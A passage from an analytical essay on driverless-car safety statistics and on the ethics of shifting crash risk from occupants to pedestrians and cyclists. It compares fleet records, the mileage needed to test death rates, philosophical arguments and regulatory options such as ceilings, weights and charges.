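Between 2021 and 2024, Teoh and colleagues identified 41 Cruise crashes in driverless operation that someone might have reported to the police. Two involved a pedestrian, one a cyclist and one a motorcyclist. Waymo had 64 such crashes, including one with a pedestrian, three with cyclists and one with a motorcyclist. Cruise had twice as many pedestrian crashes, but without its mileage, nobody can tell whether its cars were more dangerous to pedestrians than Waymo's.

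The same gap affects companies that are still operating. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that American operators must report crashes, but not how far their cars drive or whether anyone was behind the wheel. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, but other companies do not. Zoox, for example, had 10 crashes in the study serious enough to report to the police, but its crash rate cannot be calculated because there is no comparable mileage figure.

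The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Tesla is also testing driverless cars. Tesla accounts for most federal reports about driver-assistance systems, but a human has to supervise those systems, so their crash figures cannot show how safe pedestrians are around Tesla's cars when nobody is ready to take over.

Jang's comparison of crash types includes operators other than Waymo. It found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But a group's share of crashes can fall while its risk rises, and the data on other companies are sparse. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison, and only 50 of the 121 from other companies involved a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment.

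IIHS wrote to NHTSA asking it to start work on a standard requirement to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues want the figures by month and location, with separate totals for cars with and without a human supervisor. They would also replace the federal form's injury categories with the scale that American police use. To detect a risk shift, researchers would also need a record of each injured person and how that person was travelling.

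### How many miles a test of deaths needs

Waymo doesn't publish a comparison for deaths alone because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The distance needed depends on which road users' deaths are being compared.

Suppose a fleet drives m miles and nobody dies. If its true death rate were λ per mile, the probability of that happening would be e^(−λm). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

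e^(−λm) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / m ≈ 3 / m

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. That puts the upper bound on its death rate at 3 per 50 million miles, or 6 per 100 million, because any higher rate would make a record without deaths less than 5% likely. The national average in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, so the record was compatible with a death rate more than five times the national one.

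A fleet with no deaths has to drive three times a benchmark's average distance between deaths to show that its own death rate is lower. The table uses the American estimates for 2025. Even a very safe fleet will probably have some deaths over such distances, so the last column gives a more realistic requirement. It shows the distance at which a fleet whose true death rate is a fifth of the national one would have a better than four-in-five chance of passing the test. Over that distance, the fleet could have up to two deaths and still pass.

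| Deaths tested | Average miles per death | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed by a fleet with a fifth of the national rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All road users | 91 million | 273 million | 570 million |
| Pedestrians | 510 million | 1.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Motorcyclists | 580 million | 1.7 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Cyclists | 2.9 billion | 8.7 billion | 18 billion |

Testing a fleet's record on pedestrian deaths takes 5.6 times as many miles as testing its record on all deaths, because about one in every 5.6 people who die on American roads is a pedestrian. Testing its record on cyclist deaths takes 32 times as many. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months the publication reviewed. At 100 million miles every seven months, Waymo would take about nine years to drive the 1.5 billion miles needed for pedestrians and about fifty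 to drive the 8.7 billion needed for cyclists. It would take less time if its mileage grew faster, but an authority that wanted separate evidence for each major software update would have to restart the count after each one.

The lower the human death rate, the more miles a driverless fleet must drive without a death to show that its own rate is lower. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022. Against that benchmark, 224 million miles without a death would have been enough to show a lower rate with 95% confidence.

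A fleet with no deaths would pass the test for all road users at almost exactly the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. But Waymo has had at least one death, the motorcyclist's in Tempe. With one death, the upper bound is about 4.7 / m instead of 3 / m, and the required distance rises to about 430 million miles. If no pedestrian has died, the upper bound on Waymo's pedestrian death rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, 5.6 times the national pedestrian rate.

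National averages are also an imperfect benchmark for a city fleet. In the places Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million. This rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, as Waymo's method does. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's total of three crashes with a serious or fatal injury suggests it has had fewer, although the total leaves out cases for which Waymo has not yet obtained a police report. Even if all three were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal involvements about 15% of the time.

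Simulation can provide evidence sooner. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a study can only test crashes that human drivers have, so it would not have included, for example, a car pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it.

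Injury crashes offer the best indirect evidence about deaths because they are much more common than deaths. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have a pedestrian injury crash every 2.9 million miles, so a fleet with none could show an improvement in about 9 million miles. Deaths can still rise when injury crashes fall, but only if the remaining crashes are much deadlier. Each of Waymo's remaining pedestrian injury crashes would have to be about 13 times as likely to kill as a human driver's for its pedestrian deaths to have reached the human level. The figure is about 7 for cyclists and about 5 for motorcyclists.

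NHTSA's national figures for 2022 and 2023 imply that about 10% of pedestrian casualties died, a higher share than in Blincoe and colleagues' data. Allowing for unreported injuries lowers this to about 7%. At that rate, the 93 pedestrian injury crashes expected of human drivers would have caused six or seven deaths. Waymo had seven such crashes, and it reports only three crashes of any kind with a serious or fatal injury. Pedestrian deaths have therefore probably fallen too, though human drivers would perhaps have caused fewer than six, because collisions on slow city streets are less often fatal than those nationally.

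## Whether moving the risk is unfair

Waymo's record suggests that driverless cars can make every group safer, but an authority may still face a choice like the one in the invented city. In that city, Design A saves five more lives a year than Design B but makes walking and cycling more dangerous than they are with human drivers, while B makes every group safer. Whether choosing A wrongs the pedestrians depends on what people can demand in return for extra danger, and philosophers disagree about that.

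### The case for the lowest total

A pedestrian's death is as great a loss as a car occupant's, so anyone who prefers Design B has to explain why five more people should die each year. Most people seem to accept this reasoning in simple cases. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in neonatal care, reports that an overwhelming majority chose to send a lifeboat to five people rather than to one, although some egalitarian philosophers would toss a coin. But sending the lifeboat to the five only leaves the one person unrescued, whereas Design A puts pedestrians in more danger than they were in before.

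In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi gave another argument for minimising total deaths. He asked what someone would choose for a society if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. If N people live in a city and D of them die on its roads each year, that person's annual risk of dying on the roads is D/N. N is the same under either design, so the design with fewer deaths gives them the lower risk.

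Suppose a million people live in the invented city and each has only one way of getting around. The table gives each person's risk, in deaths per million people per year.

| Group | People | Human drivers | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 600,000 | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Pedestrians | 250,000 | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| Cyclists | 50,000 | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| People in other vehicles | 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
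| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | 75 | 80 |

Someone who didn't know which group they would join would choose A, because the average risk is 75 in a million instead of 80.

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that it appeals because people who don't know their own position can't bend the rules in their own favour. But Rawls did not let them assume that every position was equally likely, and he thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off. By that reasoning they would choose B, because the worst-placed people face a risk of 120 in a million under A and 80 in a million under B.

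Harsanyi's argument works even if nobody ever changes roles. That is also its weakness, because a pedestrian can agree that she would have chosen A without knowing her role and still object that she knows it now, and that A has raised her risk by a fifth. A more practical version relies on the uncertainty people face in real life, since most walk on some days and ride on others. If the city's residents shared all the roles equally, each would have a risk of 75 in a million under A, and everyone would be safer than with human drivers. This version assumes that people do share the roles fairly evenly.

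### Who walks and who rides

Everyone can gain even if some people ride more, relative to how much they walk, than others do. In the imaginary town with the two software updates, car travel caused 2 deaths per billion miles and walking caused 25. At those rates, Design A would reduce occupant deaths by 1 per billion miles ridden and increase pedestrian deaths by 5 per billion miles walked, so anyone who rode more than five miles for each mile they walked would be safer. The town's average resident rode 25 miles for each mile walked, but a resident without a car might ride hardly any and so be less safe.

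Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* makes a similar argument about people in vehicles. People usually can't predict which side of a conflict they will be on, so software that minimises total harm tends to even out their risks. Berkey allows for exceptions, such as someone who only travels along a road in one direction. People who never ride in cars are a much more common exception.

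American death rates suggest that the risk of walking falls unevenly. According to *Age-Adjusted Pedestrian Death Rates, by Race/Ethnicity* (2020), 3.6 Black people per 100,000 died as pedestrians in 2018, compared with 2.9 Hispanic people and 1.8 White people. Rates also differ greatly by sex and age. *Motor Vehicle Traffic-Related Pedestrian Deaths* gives annual rates per 100,000 for 2001 to 2010 of 2.29 for males and 0.92 for females. Among males, the rate was 0.83 for those under 15 and 6.35 for those aged 85 and over.

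These rates reflect both how much people walk and how dangerous it is for them. *The influence of socioeconomic characteristics on active travel in US metropolitan areas* found that Black, Asian and Hispanic people were less likely to walk or cycle than White people in similar circumstances and surroundings, whereas earlier national studies had found more walking among minorities. Population density and access to a car had the most influence, and income and education also mattered. Adjusting for such factors helps to explain why people walk, but someone who walks because they can't afford a car is still exposed to the dangers of walking.

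Some neighbourhoods are also more dangerous to walk in. *The Impact of Streetlight Placement on Trends and Disparities* estimates that Boston districts with an average length of road each had 33.2 pedestrian crashes between 2016 and 2023 where 80% of residents were people of colour, and 20.8 where 29% were. Some of the people hit may have lived elsewhere. *Racial disparities in pedestrian-related injury hospitalizations in the United States* also reports higher mortality and more severe injuries among Black and Hispanic pedestrians.

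At 2018 rates, a one-fifth rise in pedestrian deaths, as under Design A, would mean about 0.7 more deaths per 100,000 Black Americans and 0.4 more per 100,000 White Americans. But Design A also halves occupant deaths. A group with a pedestrian death rate of 3.6 per 100,000 would have fewer deaths overall if its occupant death rate were above 1.4, and the national occupant death rate in 2025 was about 6.7. Design A would therefore probably benefit every large racial group, as long as the new cars were available to everyone.

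Averages this broad still hide people who would lose, such as those in any group who can't afford a car or can no longer drive. The balance would also be worse if the new cars mostly carried richer people, as in Koopman's example of rich robotaxi passengers and poorer pedestrians. The practical version of the argument from ignorance is therefore strong for people who regularly both walk and ride, but it doesn't justify the extra danger to someone who almost always walks.

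### The complaint of the person who loses

Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that a policy is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. In the invented city, choosing A over B raises each pedestrian's risk of dying by 40 in a million, while choosing B over A raises each occupant's risk by 30 in a million. The pedestrian has the larger complaint, so on this reasoning the authority should choose B, even though more people would die.

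If B were not available, the same reasoning would favour A. Keeping human drivers would deny each occupant a risk reduction of 50 in a million, while switching to A would raise each pedestrian's risk by only 20 in a million. A contractualist can therefore accept a risk shift when the people it benefits would lose more if it were rejected than others would lose if it were adopted. Pedestrians have a much stronger complaint against A when the authority could have chosen an option that was better for them.

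These comparisons measure each person's complaint by the risk they face beforehand. Some contractualists think complaints should instead be measured by what eventually happens to each person. Some pedestrians would die under A but not under B, and some occupants would die under B but not under A. Each would lose their life, so their complaints tie when compared one at a time. If the number of deaths breaks the tie, the authority will again minimise total deaths.

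Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who specialises in risk, starts from the idea that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of a disputed kind of biological research, explains why he doesn't treat the right as absolute. Driving down a street puts its residents at risk without their agreement, and ordinary life would stop if nobody could ever impose such a risk. Hansson therefore allows a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that "works to the advantage of the individual risk-exposed person", not just to the advantage of society as a whole.

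A rise of 20 in a million in annual risk would add up to about 1 in 1,000 for each pedestrian over fifty years, and across the city it kills five more pedestrians every year. Someone might still argue that the rise is too small to violate anyone's rights. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, accepts that rights may lose their force when probabilities are small enough, but says nobody has found a credible way to set the limit. It adds that a fixed limit would be implausible if it ignored the benefits of taking the risk.

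Whether Design A passes Hansson's test depends on what counts as the system. A pedestrian who never rides in a car still eats food that lorries deliver and may one day need an ambulance, so road traffic as a whole probably benefits her. But replacing human drivers with Design A doesn't bring her any more food or ambulances. If the authority has to justify the change itself, it needs to show that she gains something new, such as cheap rides she would use. Even then, she could ask why she should face more danger than she would under Design B.

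### Whether consent can justify the risk

The passenger in a driverless taxi has chosen to ride in it, but the cyclist beside it has made no such choice. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, draws a similar distinction between risks individuals choose, such as eating fatty food, and risks society tends to impose on them. Cyclists know that roads are dangerous, but their decision to use one is weak evidence of consent if they have no other way to get to work.

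Borenstein and colleagues describe automated cars on public roads as a large experiment conducted without anything close to informed consent from the people nearby. *Dominating Risk Impositions* objects to the unequal power behind decisions about where to test driverless cars, which companies and state officials make with no legal duty to consult the residents who will share their streets. On this view, residents have a complaint about their treatment even if the cars turn out to be safe.

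Residents also depend on companies and officials to estimate the danger correctly. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson points out that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. This is a particular concern for cyclists, because a fleet has to drive a very long distance before its record can show a change in cyclist deaths.

Requiring everyone's consent would let one resident keep all cars off a street, including cars that would make it safer. Consultation is more realistic. An authority could publish the expected change in risk for each group and hear objections before approving a fleet. This would not by itself make an unfair shift fair, because the people who gain could outvote those who lose.

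### Who creates the danger

Berkey argues that the people who create a danger should bear more of it. Pedestrians put nobody else at risk just by walking, and cyclists create relatively little danger, while people who ride in cars benefit from exposing others to serious injury or death. It may therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian, even if that is the only way to protect several occupants. Berkey finds this plausible but doesn't defend it in detail.

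This is a reason to reject Design A, which makes cars safer for their occupants and more dangerous for people who create little danger. But it is hard to apply to every occupant. A child in the back seat did not choose to drive, and a patient on the way to hospital may have had no alternative. Some pedestrians also create danger, for example by running across a fast road.

Berkey considers the reply that people who switch to automated cars make the roads safer and so deserve a larger share of the benefit. He would accept this if automated cars cost no more than ordinary ones, because anyone who kept driving an ordinary car would then be choosing to impose extra risk. But as long as the safer cars are mainly available to richer people, he thinks their owners can't claim a reward for a choice that others can't afford to make.

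Much of his chapter concerns automated cars that put their own occupants first. In one example, a bus carrying 31 people, including the driver, has swerved into an automated car's path on a cliff road. If the car carries on, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff and killing everyone on board. If the car hits the cliff wall instead, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus has a 99% chance of getting through safely. Carrying on results in about 28 expected deaths, and hitting the wall results in fewer than 0.5.

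In another case, an automated SUV can't stop before reaching a small car stranded across its lane. Hitting the car would almost certainly kill its passenger. Steering into a concrete wall would give the SUV's occupant a 2% chance of dying. Swerving across the other lane would be safest for the SUV's occupant, but an oncoming truck would then have a 70% chance of hitting the stranded car, and that collision would have a 90% chance of killing both people in it. That comes to 1.26 expected deaths, about sixty times the 0.02 expected from hitting the wall.

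Minimising deaths would prevent the worst outcome in both cases, so they are good arguments against putting occupants first, but not against the expected-fatality objective. Berkey wants software to spread risk as equally as possible among everyone whom vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. He thinks reducing total harm is generally such a reason, even if some people lose. His general principle would therefore allow Design A, although his view about people who create danger counts against it.

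Berkey also objects to some unequal gains. Suppose automated cars had 70% fewer crashes, but when they collided with ordinary cars, people in the ordinary cars died five times as often as those in the automated ones. He would find this unacceptable if the difference arose because the software prioritised its own occupants, and those occupants were much richer. He agrees that if everyone were still safer than before, this would be better than keeping human drivers, but argues that companies could offer the same total benefit and share it more fairly. This depends on people being willing to buy the fairer cars, and he thinks they would be if they understood how much safer those cars were than ordinary ones.

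His conclusion about companies is less convincing. He argues that no company should be the first to sell cars that favour their occupants, but that once one does, it is probably permissible for its competitors to do the same, because holding back would no longer protect anyone. Selling the same car could then be seriously wrong for the first company but acceptable for its competitors. A law that applied to every company would avoid this problem, and he calls it the ideal solution.

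### Duties to people outside the car

A company can also make its cars look safer by asking other people to take more precautions. Borenstein and colleagues quote the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who advised people around automated cars to "be lawful" and "be considerate". The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that self-driving cars were supposed to eliminate traffic deaths without everyone else having to change their behaviour. Borenstein and colleagues agree that everyone on the road has some responsibility for safety, but think it would be wrong for a company to make pedestrians mainly responsible for avoiding its cars. When no human is driving, this could transfer the driver's traditional duties, and the blame for a crash, to pedestrians.

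Their main example is a proposal for cyclists to carry electronic beacons that automated cars can detect. Beacons could help the cars notice people their cameras tend to miss, including people with darker skin if the software is worse at recognising them. But cyclists might have to buy the beacons and give up some privacy. Many would forget them or not know about them, and designers might rely on beacons so heavily that cyclists without one would be in more danger than before.

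Suppose each cyclist has a 10-in-a-million risk of dying each year. Beacons reduce this to 4 in a million for cyclists who carry one but raise it to 15 in a million for those who don't. If 70% carry one, the average falls to 7.3 in a million, so fewer cyclists die in total. But the risk rises by 50% for the other 30%, who perhaps include many visitors and poorer people. Even comparing the average risk for all cyclists with its baseline would not reveal this increase.

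Cyclists in many countries already have to use lights after dark, so a duty to be visible is not new. But a beacon would mainly make up for weaknesses in companies' sensors. A company that saves money by using a cheaper sensor has more reason to pay for the beacons than a cyclist does.

Borenstein and colleagues also discuss requiring developers to show that their cars make people outside them safer than human-driven cars do, although someone would have to decide what counts as proof. They think governments should consider automated public transport more seriously, since fewer vehicles under central control would make it easier to protect people outside them. They don't say how many occupants' lives an authority should be willing to give up for the safety of people outside the car.

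### Three objections to protecting each group

The simplest objection is that more people may die, as they would if the authority chose B over A. Berkey gives reducing deaths priority over equal shares partly to avoid "levelling down", which means making some people worse off without helping anyone else. But choosing B isn't levelling down, because it would save 13 people in the other groups, although 18 more occupants would die.

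An authority that cares about both fairness and the total could give extra weight to deaths outside the new cars. Counting each of these as 1.4 occupant deaths would be enough to make B preferable to A. In Goodall's example, where 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians die, rejecting the change would require a weight of more than ten. Someone can therefore reasonably prefer B to A and still accept the change in Goodall's example.

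Another objection is that the baseline may be unfair. Black Americans' pedestrian death rate was twice that of White Americans in 2018, so a change that affected neither group would shift no risk but would preserve the difference. A baseline can also include an unfair advantage. If a city banned its heaviest cars, their owners might be in more danger, but only because they had lost protection that endangered other people.

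The comparison year also matters. The American pedestrian death rate rose from 1.7 per 100,000 in 2009 to 2.2 in 2018. A fleet that brought the rate to 2.0 would make pedestrians safer than in 2018 but less safe than in 2009.

A defender of baselines can reply that they only show whether a change adds to someone's danger. The authority still has to decide whether the added danger is fair, and the history of the baseline can help it decide. Adding risk is harder to justify when the people affected already face an unfairly high risk, and easier when their safety has come at others' expense. Correcting an unfair baseline may therefore require shifting some risk to the people who have benefited from it.

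The last objection is that the result can depend on how people are grouped. A company could hide a rise in cyclist deaths by combining cyclists with motorcyclists, or a critic could test so many small groups that one appeared worse off by chance. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

Contractualists don't need to choose groups in principle, because they compare individuals. But nobody can measure each person's risk, so an authority has to use groups to estimate it. It can limit manipulation by naming the groups before it sees the results. The best groups are of people whom a design is likely to affect in the same way and who can't easily avoid the danger, such as wheelchair users if the software has trouble recognising wheelchairs. The authority might still miss a group, which is a reason to keep looking for patterns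 rather than rely only on the total.

### What people accept

In 2016, Bonnefon and colleagues published six online surveys, each of between 182 and 451 Americans, about how automated cars should treat their passengers and other people. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. Minimising deaths gives no reason to prefer either person in that case, so participants may have favoured the passenger or disliked having the car swerve.

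Participants rated their likelihood of buying a car on a 100-point scale. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a family member to save more pedestrians, and 50 for one that would protect them. In a separate survey, the medians were 21 for a car that the government required to minimise casualties and 59 for an unregulated one.

Other experiments also found support for saving the larger number. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put people in a virtual car and had them choose which of two lanes to drive in. Most spared as many people as possible. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people to program a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected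 people's choices.

People's choices also depend on whose position they imagine themselves in. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an earlier experiment by Frank and colleagues, in which people who imagined being the passenger were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who imagined being the pedestrian. Most of those who imagined being the passenger still chose to save the pedestrian.

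Most of these studies involved emergencies in which somebody had to be harmed. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) tested a situation closer to ordinary driving. A representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany saw an automated car between two other road users, and each participant moved it left or right to any of 99 positions. The middle position minimised the chance of a crash, and any crash would kill everyone involved.

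When one of the other cars carried more people, participants moved the automated car away from it and towards the emptier one. They did much the same when they imagined riding in the automated car, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk. In a follow-up test, 92% of 108 participants knew that the middle was safest for the automated car, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result.

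Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference could have been due to chance. Krügel and Uhl point out that the cyclist's greater fragility can't have been the reason, because every crash in the study was equally fatal. The study therefore doesn't show how much extra room people would give cyclists in real traffic, where the person in the car would be more likely to survive.

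The participants also accepted a shift in risk, because moving away from the fuller car endangered the person driving alone. That person had done nothing to deserve it, and nobody asked the participants to imagine being that driver. The participants' choices may still be defensible, but they don't show that the lone driver would agree.

Experts can be in a similar position. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They showed the specialists a car behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger was on the way to an important meeting, and the oncoming lane was empty, but a double yellow line prohibited overtaking.

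Only one expert, a legal specialist, said the car should stay behind. Several said it should overtake, because waiting could frustrate other drivers, make the cyclist uncomfortable or create danger. The experts generally put safety first, and most thought a car could break traffic law for a good enough reason. But the questions mainly asked what the car would do, not what it should do, so the answers can't be used to count how many experts supported each option. The researchers also found participants through their own contacts and referrals, and chose them for their knowledge of automated vehicles, not because they cycled.

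Support for automated cars also differs between road users. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than drivers did. Pedestrians and cyclists may expect to benefit from fewer human drivers, but they might still reject a car that endangered them more than human drivers do.

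*What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from public surveys, which may not reflect real situations. Even an accurate survey could not establish that a design is fair, because a majority can approve of something that is unfair to everyone else. If everyone in the invented city voted for the design that made them safest, Design A would beat Design B by 600,000 votes to 400,000. The occupants would also win a vote for a change that saved one occupant but killed ten more pedestrians.

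## Rules that limit risk shifting and what they cost in lives

A majority can vote to make itself safer at other people's expense, so an authority that wants to protect pedestrians and cyclists may need a rule that doesn't depend on a vote. The simplest is a group ceiling, under which no named group's risk may rise above its baseline, whatever happens to total expected deaths. The authority could also give some deaths more weight than others, or charge manufacturers for the danger their cars pose to people outside them.

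The table repeats the expected deaths per year in the invented city and adds a fleet in which half the automated cars use one design and half use the other. Deaths are assumed to change in proportion to each design's share of the fleet.

| Group | Human drivers | Design A | Design B | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 60 | 30 | 48 | 39 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Cyclists | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
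| People in other vehicles | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 80 | 77.5 |

### What a ceiling costs

Design A exceeds the ceilings for pedestrians and cyclists, while Design B stays within all four ceilings. If the authority can choose only one design, it must choose B, and five more people die each year than under A.

With a mixed fleet, the authority can halve that loss of life. If a share s of the cars uses A and the rest use B, the city has 20 + 10s pedestrian deaths, 4 + 2s cyclist deaths and 80 − 5s deaths in total. The ceilings of 25 pedestrian deaths and 5 cyclist deaths both limit s to a half, which gives a total of 77.5. Moving another tenth of the fleet to A would cause 1.2 more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists and prevent 1.7 among people in vehicles. At that point, the authority is therefore accepting about 1.4 deaths in vehicles for each pedestrian or cyclist death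 it prevents.

Pedestrians in the mixed city are as safe as they were with human drivers, while occupant deaths fall by 35%. A ceiling allows this unequal gain because it only prevents risk shifts. Risk can also shift between neighbourhoods without changing the citywide average. Suppose all the A cars served the north of the city and all the B cars served the south, with half the pedestrian deaths in each at baseline. Pedestrian deaths would rise from 12.5 to 15 in the north and fall from 12.5 to 10 in the south. To prevent that, the authority would need to set a separate ceiling for each district or require companies to spread the two designs evenly.

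The number of extra deaths a ceiling causes depends heavily on which other designs are available. If B didn't exist, even a few A cars would push pedestrian deaths above the ceiling, so the city would have to keep its human drivers. That would save six pedestrians and cyclists a year, but 31 more people in vehicles would die. If engineers had already built the improved version of A, with 24 pedestrian deaths, 4 cyclist deaths and 67 deaths in total, the ceiling would cause no extra deaths, because the design with the fewest total deaths would also meet it.

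A ceiling can also give a company a reason to build that improved version. Suppose the company would otherwise have sold A indefinitely, but under a ceiling it finishes the improved version after two years. During those two years the city uses B and loses ten more lives than it would have with A. The improved version then saves eight more lives a year than A would have, so the city recovers the loss in 15 months. If the company never finishes the improved version, the city keeps losing five more lives a year than it would have with A.

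### Giving some deaths more weight

Instead of setting a limit, the authority could multiply pedestrian and cyclist deaths by a weight w before adding them to the rest. The weighted totals are then

Design A: 39 + 36w

Design B: 56 + 24w

B has the lower total when w is greater than 17/12, or about 1.42. The threshold was slightly lower, at 1.4, when the weight also applied to people in other vehicles, because B protects them too.

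The mixed fleet's weighted sum is always halfway between those of A and B, so the mixed fleet never scores better than both. The authority would choose all A at weights below 1.42 and all B at weights above it. Under a ceiling, it could choose half of each and lose 2.5 lives instead of five.

With a moderate weight, by contrast, the choice depends on which alternatives are available. With a weight of 2, the authority would choose B over A, but if B didn't exist it would choose A over human drivers. It would prefer human drivers to A only if the weight were above about 5.2. This flexibility means that a weight sets no limit on the increase in pedestrian deaths, since any increase is acceptable if it saves enough people in vehicles.

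A very high weight can lead to more deaths than a ceiling. The improved version of A has four more pedestrian deaths than B and the same number of cyclist deaths, but 17 fewer deaths in vehicles. If the weight were above 4.25, the authority would choose B, and 13 more people would die each year. A ceiling would permit the improved version of A because it makes every group safer than human drivers do.

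The authority would also have to defend its choice of weight. It can't justify the weight by saying that a collision is more likely to kill a pedestrian, because the expected number of deaths already includes that. It could argue that pedestrians create little danger for others, but that doesn't establish how large the weight should be. The authority would choose A with a weight of 1.4 and B with a weight of 1.5, so a difference too small for anyone to justify would decide whether 12 more pedestrians and cyclists die each year. A company that knew its design's figures would have good reason to lobby for 1.4.

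Still, weighting deaths has an advantage over the equality terms in some planners. As long as every death has a positive weight, making one person less safe can lower the weighted total only if someone else becomes safer.

### Charging manufacturers

Car buyers will pay for their own safety, but few will pay extra to protect strangers. A government could compensate for this by charging manufacturers for the deaths their cars cause among people outside them.

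Suppose customers are willing to pay $10 million for each occupant death that a design prevents, and the government charges the manufacturer $10 million for each death outside the vehicle. Compared with Design B, Design A prevents 18 occupant deaths and adds 13 outside. The manufacturer could earn $180 million more from customers with A and would pay $130 million more in charges, so it would still choose A. The charge would have to exceed about $13.8 million per death to make B more profitable. The charge is therefore a weight on outside deaths, expressed in money. If it equals what customers pay to prevent an occupant death, it leads the manufacturer to minimise total deaths, even when that shifts risk from one group to another.

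That would still be better than having no charge. Suppose a third design would cut occupant deaths to 29, one fewer than A, but raise deaths outside the vehicle to 60. Without a charge, the manufacturer would choose this design because its customers would be slightly safer, and 89 people would die each year. With the charge, it would choose A, and 75 would die.

The revenue could also protect the people whom A endangers. A causes 45 deaths outside the vehicles each year, so the charge would raise $450 million. If the city spent this on protected cycle lanes and safer crossings, it might bring pedestrian and cyclist deaths back below their baselines while keeping A's benefit to occupants. Putting the money into general government funds would not reduce the danger to pedestrians and cyclists.

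Deaths are easy to count, but charging for each one would make a small company's bill depend on luck. At $10 million per death, a company whose cars caused an average of one death outside the car every two years would pay nothing in about 61% of years and at least $10 million in the rest. It could insure against this, as companies already do against liability claims. The government could instead charge for estimated risk, but much of the information for the estimate would come from the company being charged.

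### When a ceiling is hard to apply

A ceiling limits expected deaths, but the authority can observe only actual deaths. If the city adopted B and the authority compared each group's deaths in a single year with its baseline, cyclist deaths would exceed five by chance in about 21% of years. At least one of the four groups would exceed its ceiling in about 45% of years, although everyone's risk had fallen by a fifth. Under A, cycling would become 20% more dangerous, but the test would miss this in about 45% of years, because five or fewer cyclists would die.

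Ten years of records would reduce the chance of a false alarm about cyclists under B to about 5%, but the cars would probably have had many software updates by then, so the authority has to decide what to do while the evidence is weak. If it lets a design stay on the roads until the records show that a group's risk has risen, A could be in use for years. Refusing approval until the records show that no group's risk has risen will also keep B off the roads, and 20 more people will die each year. Showing this for cyclists could take billions of miles of driving, unless the authority accepted indirect evidence such as injury crashes or tests of how closely cars pass.

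The more groups people are divided into, the more likely it is that no design will meet every ceiling. Suppose B's software is poor at recognising wheelchairs and raises wheelchair users' expected deaths from 0.2 to 0.3 a year. If wheelchair users have their own ceiling and A has the same fault, the authority must reject both designs. It would then give up B's saving of 20 lives a year to prevent one death every ten years. Ignoring the fault would also be unfair, because it raises each wheelchair user's risk by 50%. The authority could approve B on condition that the manufacturer corrects the fault by a fixed date and that the cars stay away from places such as hospital entrances until then.

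A fixed baseline also allows later updates to undo safety gains. Once B has reduced pedestrian deaths to 20, an update could raise them to 25 and still meet the original ceiling. The authority could lower the ceiling after every improvement, but then a company that made pedestrians much safer would have less freedom in its next design, which might discourage it from trying. A fixed baseline can also become outdated as human driving changes. If automatic braking in ordinary cars would have cut pedestrian deaths to 18 anyway, B would leave pedestrians worse off than they would be without it, even while meeting the old ceiling of 25.

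### Koopman and Widen's separate conditions

Koopman and Widen want a fleet to meet several conditions, and a good result on one can't make up for failing another. The fleet must cause less total harm than human drivers, avoid transferring risk to vulnerable groups, drive without negligence and follow the industry's safety standards. Design A meets the condition on total harm but not the one on risk transfer.

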